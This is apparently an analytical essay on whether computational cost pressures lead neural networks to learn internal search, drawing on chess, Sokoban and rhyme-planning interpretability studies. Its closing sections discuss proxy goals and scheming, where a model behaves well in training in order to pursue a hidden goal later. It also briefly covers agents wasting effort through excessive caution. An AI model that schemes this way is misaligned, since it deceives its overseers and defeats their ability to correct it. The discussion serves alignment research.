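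Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, avoid counting layers. They treat a network as a circuit whose basic operations take at most two numbers, and measure the longest path from input to output. In one of their examples, a network has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input and applies a simple function to the result, which takes 2 steps.
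- The second multiplies (1 step), adds four numbers in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output multiplies (1 step) and adds four numbers (2 steps), for a total of 3.

The depth is therefore 9, although the network has only three layers. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on depth from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These are only upper limits because a shallower circuit might compute the same function.

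Applying Brown-Cohen and colleagues' method to the brain makes the comparison fairer. A neuron with 10,000 inputs would need one step to weight them, 14 to add them in pairs and one to decide whether to fire, or 16 in total. Half a second of brain activity, which is about a hundred such neurons in sequence, comes to about 1,600 steps. One pass through a Gemma 3 model could therefore be roughly three to seven times as deep. Even a network with only 28 layers, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed, has a depth of up to 4,096. The 1,600 figure is rough because real neurons do more than add up their inputs.

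A model can take many more steps in sequence if it writes before answering. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates that about 200 matrix multiplications in sequence take some 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens a second. In the half-second that a person needs to name a picture, such a model could write 25 tokens, performing 5,000 matrix multiplications in sequence. Serial time is therefore scarce for a model only when it must answer without writing first.

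The limit on a single pass may matter a great deal for planning. In the transformer, the usual design for language models, later layers can send information back to earlier ones only by writing a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that long enough serial reasoning must appear in the chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its answer. They cite a mathematical result that very shallow circuits cannot solve a standard form of planning problem if some widely believed conjectures are true. The result is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it does not rule out that a model can make small plans within a single pass.

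Designers can also change the limit on the depth of hidden computation. Some experimental models feed their internal state back into the network without turning it into words, and a thousand such steps multiply that depth by about a thousand. Memory that stores a model's internal state from one conversation to the next would remove any fixed limit.

A model's measured hidden depth can depend on whether people can interpret its intermediate text. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of text and revises it in up to 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates that its hidden depth is about 1.1 times that of a similar Gemma 4 model if people can interpret the drafts. If they can't, all the revisions count as one hidden computation, and the depth is roughly 48 times as great. In practice the model stops after 12 to 16 steps, which cuts the larger figure to about a third. Engineers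 can raise the serial limit on a network by choosing another design, but evolution could not make neurons a hundred times faster.

### The genome as a narrow channel

Evolution shapes the brain's connections indirectly, by selecting DNA that guides the brain's growth. DNA is far too small to list every connection. The human genome has about three billion letters of 2 bits each, or about 6 billion bits. If each of 85 billion neurons has 1,000 connections, and naming the target of each connection takes 36 bits, a full list needs about 3 million billion bits, roughly half a million times what the genome can hold.

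*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) argues that because the genome is small, evolution favours compact rules for growing connections and adjusting them through experience. It predicts that such brains will have reusable parts rather than a separate circuit for each task. Search fits this description well, since one method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of turns for every maze. The genome's small size is therefore a reason for evolution to favour search, separate from any benefit search brings when it is used.

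Gradient descent sets each parameter directly. A network with 27 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, holds 216 billion bits, or 36 times as much as the human genome, so it has room for a huge number of specific answers. This supports Vendrov's point that gradient descent has no bottleneck comparable to the genome.

Training still somewhat favors compactness. Hubinger and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to fit simple functions even when nothing penalizes complicated ones, and that a network of limited size has to use its parameters efficiently. They also describe how a narrow channel like the genome could return if a learned system had to design networks for many different problems using a single method.

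Researchers have built artificial versions of the channel. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes algorithms in which a small "genomic" network generates the connections of a larger one. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), networks built this way performed as well as directly trained ones, with much more compressible connections. This is evidence that a narrow channel need not harm performance. It is only weak evidence about search, because a compact general rule can be a rule for recognizing things, and neither test task required choosing an action by its outcome. The tasks were parity (whether a count is odd or even) and matching a stimulus to an earlier one.

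Learning within an animal's lifetime resembles gradient descent more closely than evolution does, since experience changes individual synapses without passing through the genome. But the genome, shaped by evolution, rebuilds the machinery for planning in every generation, so a rat that forms a habit doesn't remove that machinery from its offspring. In a network, gradient descent both builds the machinery and adjusts it during training.

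### Where people give up and models go on

In 2025, de Varda and colleagues reported that reasoning models write more on the problems that take people longer. This suggests that people and models divide their effort in similar ways. But a model could write more on hard problems in general and still stop too early or too late on individual ones.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The main data came from H-ARC, a set of 400 visual puzzles in which people work out a rule from examples and apply it to a grid. Wang used 4,091 human attempts and the reasoning of six openly available models, measuring people's effort in seconds and the models' in tokens. These units aren't comparable, so the analysis uses the ratio of effort between successful and failed attempts within each group.

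People's successful attempts at a puzzle lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' successful reasoning was about 21% shorter than their failed reasoning. When Wang analysed both groups together, the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.61. People seem to have abandoned some puzzles early and worked longer on those they solved. But they also kept working on some puzzles they failed, with a median of 16 changes to the grid in the quickest quarter of failed attempts and 79 in the slowest.

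Compared with successful reasoning of the same length, the models' failed reasoning on H-ARC also contained more expressions of hesitation, such as "wait" and "actually". On Cortes, a set of problems about relations between things, their failed reasoning was more repetitive.

The pattern varied between tasks. Results on a set of short stories requiring intuitive judgments went in the same direction as those on H-ARC, although the human difference was not statistically significant on its own. On Cortes, successful attempts were longer for both groups when Wang analysed the groups separately, though each model made only five to eight errors. The released data contained only one attempt per model at each problem, so the comparison is mostly between different models on the same puzzle. It cannot show when one model would stop if it tried the same puzzle many times.

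Resource rationality offers an explanation for the difference. Suppose a person has a 2% chance of solving a puzzle in the next minute, solving it is worth 10 to her, and a minute of her time is worth 0.5. The expected gain from another minute is 0.2, less than her time is worth, so she should stop. A model whose training rewards correct answers and does not penalize length should keep trying, since any chance of success is better than none.

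Wang mentions other possibilities: a model may overestimate the progress it will make, or its training may have rewarded features of long answers for their own sake. Randomly assigning token limits to runs of the same model would help separate these explanations. If accuracy kept rising with the limit, the extra reasoning would be useful on average, even though many long attempts fail. Vankov and colleagues reported in 2026 that more reasoning effort made little difference to accuracy in five of six tasks, which suggests that much of that effort is wasted. De Varda's group replied that reasoning length is linked to accuracy.

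Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They gave DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 puzzles in which two of several variables determined an outcome. A solver can test each pair in turn or use each observation to eliminate many pairs at once. With 16 variables there are 120 possible pairs. If the outcome occurs only when both variables are on, seeing it with eight variables on leaves 28 possible pairs. If it occurs when exactly one of the two is on, the same observation leaves 64.

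As the number of variables grew, the models shifted from testing pairs to eliminating them, though much less when elimination removed fewer candidates. Their answers also grew steadily longer with the number of variables and observations. Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges without any reward for saving computation. The results support the narrower claim that models adapt their method to the problem. A model that optimized only for accuracy might do the same, and both methods take a similar amount of computation in the worst case. The models may also have picked up the preference from text written by people, who do have reasons to save effort.

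AI agents that use tools can waste effort before they start a task. *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes an agent that spends several minutes rereading a website's files to replace one icon. Yin and Feng propose an agent that estimates how much work a task needs, tries the smallest plan, and looks further only if a check fails. On 121 simulated edits, it succeeded every time, at 85% lower cost than an agent that read everything first and 16% lower cost than one that already adapted its reading to the task. Yin and Feng chose the cost weights and built the simulator so that every agent could make the edits. In a small test with a real model, GPT-4o, unnecessary reading was less severe. The savings are therefore estimates of how much excessive caution could waste.

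### Charging for length

Developers can create the missing pressure by charging for tokens. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) writes out the usual reward, which researchers including Su and Cardie used in 2025. A correct answer earns

1 − γ × length

and a wrong one earns nothing. Here γ is a small number that sets the price of each token.

Suppose γ is 0.0002 and a model can answer in 500 tokens or reason for 2,000. On an easy problem, it is right 90% of the time if it answers briefly and 95% if it reasons at length. On a hard problem, those rates are 20% and 80%. The table gives the average reward.

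| Problem | Answer in 500 tokens | Reason for 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Hard | 0.18 | 0.48 |

The best policy is to answer easy problems briefly and reason through hard ones. If γ doubles to 0.0004, reasoning and a quick guess both earn 0.16 on the hard problem, and any higher γ favours the quick guess.

Under this reward, a wrong answer earns nothing whatever its length, so each token lowers the expected reward by γ times the probability that the model answers correctly. On a problem that the model has almost no chance of solving, writing more barely lowers the expected reward. A person loses the time she spends whether or not she succeeds, which may be one reason people abandon hopeless puzzles sooner.

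*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.005 for every token whether or not the answer was correct. After 50 training steps, its average answer on a set of school problems fell from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. The token penalty averaged 0.39 for the original answers, leaving an average reward of 0.15, and 0.15 for the shorter ones, leaving 0.21. The shorter answers received a higher average reward despite being wrong more often, so training had followed the reward correctly and the penalty was too high.

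Penalties on reasoning length work better when they are more selective. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates how much each reasoning step raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and places more of the penalty on steps that contribute little. The method cut reasoning length by 64.3% on average and improved accuracy by 5.7%. Much of the original reasoning was apparently redundant, as one would expect if training had not penalized length.

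An approach from 2024 applies the value of computation directly. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe how De Sabbata and colleagues rewarded a chain of reasoning by

log(probability of the right answer with the reasoning ÷ probability without it) − γ × length

If a 500-token chain raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the first term is about 1.39. With γ at 0.001, the length penalty is 0.5, so reasoning is worthwhile. If the chain raises the probability only from 0.9 to 0.95, the first term is about 0.05, which is less than the penalty, and the model does better by answering immediately. Models trained this way wrote short chains for easy problems and long ones for hard problems, much as resource rationality predicts for people.

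These experiments measure length and accuracy, and solving a mathematics problem need not involve goal-directed search. But they show that gradient descent can respond quickly to a penalty on thinking, and that the result depends on how large the penalty is and which steps it applies to.

### Where the pressure is stronger, weaker or absent

| Cost | Pressure on AI compared with brains | Main reason |
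|---|---|---|
| Tissue and machinery | Weaker | Developers fix the size in advance and spread the expense over many copies |
| Another step of thinking | Absent by default, but possibly much stronger under a length penalty | A token matters to training only if the objective or a limit counts it |
| Serial steps | Possibly stronger within one pass, weaker once the model can write | A pass has a fixed depth, while written reasoning can continue for many passes |
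| Competing uses | Weaker between requests, possibly strong inside a pass | Chips can serve many users, but a fixed network has to divide its operations |
| Development | Weaker | One training run serves every copy |
| Fitting through the genome | Mostly absent | Gradient descent sets parameters directly |

The fifth premise therefore holds only in part, and the ways it fails have opposite effects on whether we should expect models to plan. When training doesn't penalize tokens, a model is under less pressure than an animal to avoid long deliberation, so the survival of planning in brains is some reason to expect it in models that write out their reasoning. That expectation is weaker because models don't pass through a genome, which removes one of evolution's reasons for building compact search machinery.

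Evidence from brains is least informative about heavy length penalties. Concentrating raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, and the opportunity cost of thinking is high at some moments and almost nothing at others. The penalty on Llama-3.2-1B, by contrast, applied to every token on every problem, and for an average answer it equalled 39% of the reward for being correct.

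## Whether networks with fixed compute learn to search

A network that has to answer in a single pass can do only a limited amount of computation. Vendrov expects that networks trained under such a limit will not learn to search wherever good heuristics are available. Researchers can now check this by examining the internal activity of networks that play games or write verse.

### How to look for search inside a network

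To find out whether a network searches, researchers examine its internal computations, because good play alone does not show that it searches. Similarly, a fast correct answer does not show how a person reached it.

One way to look for search is to train a probe, a small program that learns to predict something from the network's internal activity, such as where a chess piece will land two turns later. If the probe succeeds, and a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network fails, the trained network's activity contains that information. But the network may not have planned the move. The probe may be predicting it from information about the current state of the game, much as a passenger can predict where a train will be in ten minutes from its location and speed.

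Researchers can also change the network's activity and watch how the agent behaves. If they replace the pattern that seems to stand for "go left round the wall" with the one for "go right", and the agent goes right, then the pattern guides the action. But either search or a heuristic could have produced the pattern.

A further test is to give the network more time, which should improve its answers if it is searching but not if it is recalling a stored response. This works only for networks that can run for longer, and a heuristic that refines a rough guess in stages might improve too. Goal-directed search requires comparing different lines of events, and even a network that passes all these tests may be following only one.

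### Grandmaster chess without look-ahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a chess program that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position from 10 million human games on Lichess. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to compute one at a time. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the estimate from the position and the move alone.

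In blitz games on Lichess, the network was rated 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions had appeared in its training data. The table compares it with two other programs in a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
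|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Transformer of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | Not tested | 95.4% | Not tested |

Memorization can't explain the results, since almost every game reaches positions that no one has played before. But the network could be using learned heuristics that work well in new positions rather than searching internally. Adding search still helps a network this strong, raising Leela's rating by 566 points, enough to score about 96% against itself without search.

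A program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times per position, and plays the move with the highest score. This is goal-directed search one move deep, but programmers wrote the code that compares the moves. The network supplies only the estimated scores, which are compressed results of Stockfish's search.

The network's mistakes also suggest that it lacks a plan. When several moves lead to a certain win, the network gives them nearly the same score and may start one winning attack, then switch to another on its next turn. It has sometimes drawn or lost games this way. This happens partly because the training data gave the same score to a checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in five.

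Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller model while keeping the number of parameters the same. Models with four layers solved 40.5% of puzzles, those with 16 solved 81.3%, and those with 32 solved 79.5%. More layers allow more sequential steps, which search would need, but they would also help a network build complicated heuristics.

### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the neural network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela, without the search program that normally uses its proposals. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for information about a future move in those for the square where the piece will land.

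The look-ahead test used chess puzzles with one winning line. In one example, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, its internal activity for the h4 square should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

Jenner and colleagues tested this by slightly altering each position, for example by removing a piece, so that the original winning move was no longer best. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced its activity on one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position. In the tenth layer, doing this on the square of the player's second move reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a fall in its probability from 50% to 13% would. Excluding squares directly involved in the alteration or the first move, the most influential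 other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

The researchers also found a single connection that carries information from the later move's square to the earlier one. In more than 10% of puzzles, removing it had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing it had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 connections of the same component together. A probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the player's next move would land, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random parameters.

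This is strong evidence that Leela's network uses information about future moves in some positions. But the puzzles are an unusual sample. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 and kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the square the player had just moved to, as it does when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The study also examined only the winning line, so it did not test whether the network compares alternative lines.

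Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network for moves further ahead and found traces of the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The signal was weak but stronger than in a random network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the activity on the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network compares the two lines.

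The same component passed information back from the third, fifth and seventh moves when the squares formed a similar pattern. Because it works at several distances, it looks more like one reusable method than a separate trick for each distance. But the component had little effect when the squares formed other patterns, and different components mattered depending on whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

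Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. They broke its activity into features, small patterns that often have a recognizable meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". They then found the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most likely moves in a position. The two sets overlapped by 7% on average, and by 1.6% when Leela strongly preferred one move. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves side by side, largely through separate features, and compare them at the end.

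A network can assess moves side by side without considering what would happen after them. Many of the features describe the current board, and judgments based on them can be wrong in ways that search would correct. In one position that Lin and colleagues analysed, White's queen could capture a pawn and give checkmate at once, which a player looking one move ahead would have seen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, and gave 35.8% to a pawn capture that did not end the game. Removing a White pawn that had nothing to do with the checkmate raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%.

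### When heuristics overrule look-ahead

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the Leela network studied by Jenner and colleagues would play if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. A correct move might appear in a middle layer by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on 8,648 such puzzles and still found signs of look-ahead. A probe predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved.

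The final layers seem to favour safe moves. Of the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

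The last layer still improves the network's play overall. In the researchers' tournament, the network was rated 1670 when stopped one layer early and 2268 when run in full. Caution usually helps, because most sacrifices in ordinary games lose a piece for nothing. With fixed compute, training appears to have left the network with both a general preference for safety and a limited ability to look ahead, and the first sometimes overrides the second.

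Rats that have formed a habit behave similarly, since they can still know what pressing a lever achieves without acting on that knowledge. Human chess players also combine quick evaluation with look-ahead, but they can take longer over a hard move, while Leela's network does the same amount of computation for every position. Leela can spend extra time on a position by running a separate search program, which found the winning moves in these puzzles when Sandmann and colleagues let it run long enough.

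### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small grid onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner may be stuck there permanently. Moving each box toward the nearest target without planning ahead can easily make a puzzle impossible to solve.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward, without being given an explicit model for predicting what its actions would do. The agent is a recurrent network that runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal activity from one move to the next. Its computation per move is therefore fixed, but it can develop a plan over several moves.

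For each square of the grid, probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They did much better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes that usually connected each box to a target.

The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They changed the agent's activity so that the squares on the short route looked like squares it would never use and its first step pointed toward the long route. For comparison, they made the same kind of change with random patterns.

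| Layer they changed | Agent took the long route | Same, random pattern | Agent pushed the box along the long route | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent also solved more levels when it had to stand still for five moves before starting. Its predicted routes became more accurate during the wait. It began to benefit from extra time at about the same point in training as the internal routes appeared.

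This is better evidence of search than any of the chess studies, because the agent passes all three tests and the researchers could watch its plans change. In some levels it first planned a direct route, apparently found it blocked, and switched to a longer one. It also seemed to build routes from the boxes and the targets at the same time. But these observations come from selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how often the agent rejects a bad plan by predicting its result.

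The network's design also helped, because its internal activity has the same layout as the grid, so information can spread from square to square much as a route does. Looping also lets the network reuse a small set of parameters at each step of a search, which lowers the toy model's f, what it takes to build the ability to search. A network without loops has to store a separate copy of those parameters in every layer that uses them. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a network without loops too, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

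### Rhymes in language models

A language model may prepare for tokens it has not yet written. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the model already represented the word "rabbit" at the break between the lines. According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at that break, six tokens before the model wrote "rabbit".

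This looks a little like search, since the model had two candidate endings available. But the finding does not show that it worked out a line for each and chose the better one. It could have recalled words that rhyme with "grab it" and written a line to end with the strongest.

Smaller models seem to do less of this planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applied a similar analysis to Gemma-2-2B and found no evidence of planning in the same kind of poem. Its working hypothesis is that the model improvises, picking the rhyme late from sounds and themes already in the text. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that even the larger Qwen-3 models did little planning at the start of the second line. In one example, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" became active about halfway through the line and led the model to its rhyme.

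*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme word from activity at the line break. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the signal was clear only in the largest model. Such a probe can succeed even if the model has not planned the rhyme, because the last word of the first line largely determines which words could rhyme.

Interventions are more informative. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 openly available models on rhymes and on questions with a particular noun as the answer. It distinguishes forming an answer in advance from choosing earlier words to fit it, as when a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" first. Across models, the researchers could change the rhyme or the answer by altering the model's activity. Early activity can therefore influence a later word, but a strong push toward a sound might change the rhyme even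 in a model that does not normally choose its rhyme early.

The studies disagree partly because they set different standards for what counts as planning. There is good evidence that some language models prepare a word several tokens ahead, but weak evidence that they compare alternatives within a forward pass. Preparing a rhyme is also much easier than solving a Sokoban level, where an early mistake can make the level unsolvable.

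### From looking ahead to pursuing a goal

Together, the game studies are evidence against the strongest version of Vendrov's argument. Training can produce some look-ahead in a network with a fixed compute budget, even one without loops, though much of its performance still comes from heuristics. But chess and Sokoban are favourable cases, because their rules are exact and they have too many positions to memorize. Leela was also trained to predict the choices of a program that searches, which further encouraged look-ahead. The Sokoban agent was not, so it is a better example of search arising from reward alone.

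Training also didn't reward these networks for saving computation. In Colognese's terms, a fixed pass caps computation but doesn't penalize average use, so the results provide little evidence about a network that is penalized for every step.

They also don't show that a network pursues an objective across tasks. Leela has no input for a new goal, so nobody can test whether its look-ahead would adapt to one, such as losing its queen as quickly as possible. The Sokoban agent, like *Portia*, may plan well for one kind of problem and fail at others.

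A better test would train an agent on levels where each target has a visible value that varies. After training, the researcher would lower one target's value partway through a level. If the agent's internal routes to that target disappeared before its next move, and new routes led to higher-value targets, its plan would depend on the goal. The researcher could then repeat the test with a kind of goal absent from training, such as keeping a box off a target.

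## How cost pressure affects goals and deception

The Sokoban agent plans routes that take boxes to targets, which is what its designers rewarded. Other programs that search may not match their designers' aims as closely. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a maze with a blue door and some red objects. If it heads for the red objects, it still searches as well as before but pursues the wrong goal. Speed pressure can affect both whether a program searches and what it searches for, and it may improve one while making the other worse.

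### Cheap stand-in goals

Natural selection favours animals that leave many descendants, but people mostly want things like food, company, sex and freedom from pain. Hubinger and colleagues call such goals proxies. Pursuing a proxy usually leads to whatever the base optimizer (here, natural selection) selects for, and takes less computation than pursuing that target directly.

A child avoids stubbing her toe because it hurts. If she cared only about spreading her genes, she would have to work out that an injured toe might slightly reduce her chance of having children twenty years later. She would need a similar calculation for every meal and every friendship. Pain makes the toe calculation unnecessary, because evolution has in effect already done it and cached the result as a goal instead of an action.

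A program with a good proxy can use the computation it saves to make better plans, so it may do better in training than a program that pursues the intended goal directly, even if the proxy is imperfect. Hubinger and colleagues expect this advantage to grow in complex environments, where there is more to work out and more proxies to choose from. The advantage requires a fairly stable link between the proxy and the intended goal.

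"Risks from Learned Optimization" concludes that a penalty on running time may make search rarer but also favour proxy goals in the programs that still search. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each program earns a score on its training tasks and loses points for every step it computes.

| Program | Score | Steps | Result at no charge | Result at 0.5 a step | Result at 2 a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
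| Searches for the intended goal | 100 | 30 | 100 | 85 | 40 |
| Searches for a proxy | 95 | 10 | 95 | 90 | 75 |
| Follows a heuristic | 80 | 2 | 80 | 79 | 76 |

With no penalty on steps, the program with the intended goal wins. A moderate penalty favours the program with the proxy goal, which is a capable planner with the wrong goal, and a heavy penalty favours the heuristic. But the proxy program would not win at any penalty if the heuristic scored 94, or if pursuing the intended goal took 12 steps instead of 30.

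Hubinger and colleagues argue this but did not test it on trained networks. Their example from evolution may also exaggerate the problem for AI. Early humans could not discover that genes exist, so they could not have pursued evolution's goal however long they thought. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of information about what people want. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a sophisticated model would already represent ideas such as "what humans would approve of". Pursuing the intended goal might then take few extra steps.

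Limited time can also hide a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a program that could reach its goal in a simple way that happens to suit its designers, or in a complicated way that does not. It uses the simple way until it has run long enough to discover the complicated one. A model that behaves well under a tight limit on reasoning may therefore behave differently if its developer later lets it reason for longer.

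### Holding on to a goal

Evolution's proxies last a lifetime, but people also adopt goals for just an afternoon. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue in their 2025 review, *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, that this can save thought. Someone who decides at breakfast to cook a curry can spend the day working out where to buy the spices, without reconsidering the goal at every restaurant she passes. In one study they describe, people tended to choose a goal by habit, based on what had been rewarded before, and then plan flexibly how to reach it. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same combination of a stored goal and a search for ways to achieve it.

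People often keep a goal for longer than they should. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had 30 people fill nets with seafood. On each turn, participants saw how much octopus, crab and fish they could add, and earned a reward only when a net was full. A net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched lost what they had collected. The offers drifted from turn to turn, and each had a 10% chance of jumping sharply up or down.

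A model that simulated many possible future offers predicted people's choices better than simpler rules, which suggests that people were planning. But they were slower than the model to abandon a net, and the fuller the net, the more reluctant they became. As a net filled, better offers for other seafood lost influence on their choices faster than drops in the current offer did.

In a separate session, the researchers flashed the three seafood symbols on the screen between turns and asked where each had been. People located the symbol they were collecting faster and more accurately than the others. Those whose attention favoured it more tended to persist more, with a correlation of 0.50 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.73). Ignoring the alternatives saves effort but makes a better option easier to miss.

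People who lost their catch when they switched had a reason not to switch. *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) removed that reason by letting participants keep unfinished sets of tokens when they switched. Each set had seven tokens and earned 10 points when complete. In some blocks of 30 rounds, one kind of token had an 80% chance of appearing when a player tried for it, and the other two kinds each had a 20% chance. The kind with the 80% chance changed with each new block.

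A player who has six of the seven hats in a set, and a 20% chance of getting another each round, needs about five more rounds to finish. A new set of seven at 80% takes about nine, so she should finish the hats. With only four hats, she would need about 15 rounds and should switch. When another set was easier, people still usually chose the one with the most progress, and did so more often than a simulated player that always pursued the set it could finish soonest.

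Players can use their progress so far as a rough guide to how soon they will finish a set, which takes little thought because they don't have to forecast anything. Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the bias as momentum, where recent progress makes a goal seem more valuable and the extra value lasts after the progress slows. These explanations are compatible, but neither experiment measured how much thought people saved. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly also suggest that a fixed goal protects people from temptation and motivates them when the reward is distant, and either effect could produce the same persistence.

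In a further test of 26 people with brain lesions, damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, made people persist less with their goals and earn more, so persistence was a disadvantage in that game. If persistence saves thought, people should persist more when they have less time for each choice, which researchers could test. A similar effect in AI would make a system under speed pressure slow to notice that its goal was out of date.

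### What a hidden goal costs

A program with the wrong goal may behave well in training because it has worked out that good behavior will help it reach that goal later. Alignment researchers call this scheming or deceptive alignment. Scheming takes extra reasoning, so speed pressure might select against it, as Christiano argued about daemons.

Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into three kinds. The model has to conclude that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal. If it also works against its developers in the meantime, it has to reason about how to do that, and it usually earns less reward. He thinks the first kind is probably easy for a sophisticated model but is less sure about the other two.

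He makes a rough estimate for the first kind alone. Suppose a network takes up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input, and spends ten of them concluding that it should do well in training before it starts on the task. Those ten steps are 0.1% of the computation it could have spent on earning reward. The assumed limit of 10,000 steps is realistic, since it falls within the range of upper limits that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated for Gemma 3 models.

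However, a scheming program can have a simpler goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to do well in training. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a large model's parameters, so a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of them. For this saving to offset the extra reasoning that scheming requires, training would have to favour a given percentage saving in parameters a thousand times as strongly as the same percentage saving in computation. He sees no reason to expect that, and concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

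Carlsmith calls the calculation "hazy" and lists cases it may not fit. One is a network that can do the extra reasoning while other parts work on the task. If the reasoning occupied 1% of the network during those ten steps, it would use 0.001% of the computation, and if it occupied 0.1%, the two percentages would be equal. The calculation may also fail for networks that loop, and for models that can reach the conclusion once, store it in memory and reuse it.

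Storing the conclusion takes up space, as a more complicated goal would. Carlsmith adds that once "do well in training" is stored and produces good behaviour, gradient descent might keep it and remove the goal that led to it. But the old goal might instead remain, unused. Rats that press a lever out of habit still know what pressing it achieves, even though that knowledge no longer guides the action.

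Carlsmith also mentions a more speculative argument against scheming. If two equally clever people stacked bricks for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other to earn money for something else, the first would probably be better at it, since he would have tastes and rules of thumb about bricks. Carlsmith gives this argument little weight, partly because people driven by money or status often perform very well.

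### Slack in training

A difference of 0.1% matters only if training is sensitive to it. Carlsmith says training has slack when it does not optimize a model hard enough for such small differences to count. He thinks the extra reasoning and the simpler goal could both easily matter less than how much room a developer gives the model to reason or when the developer stops training.

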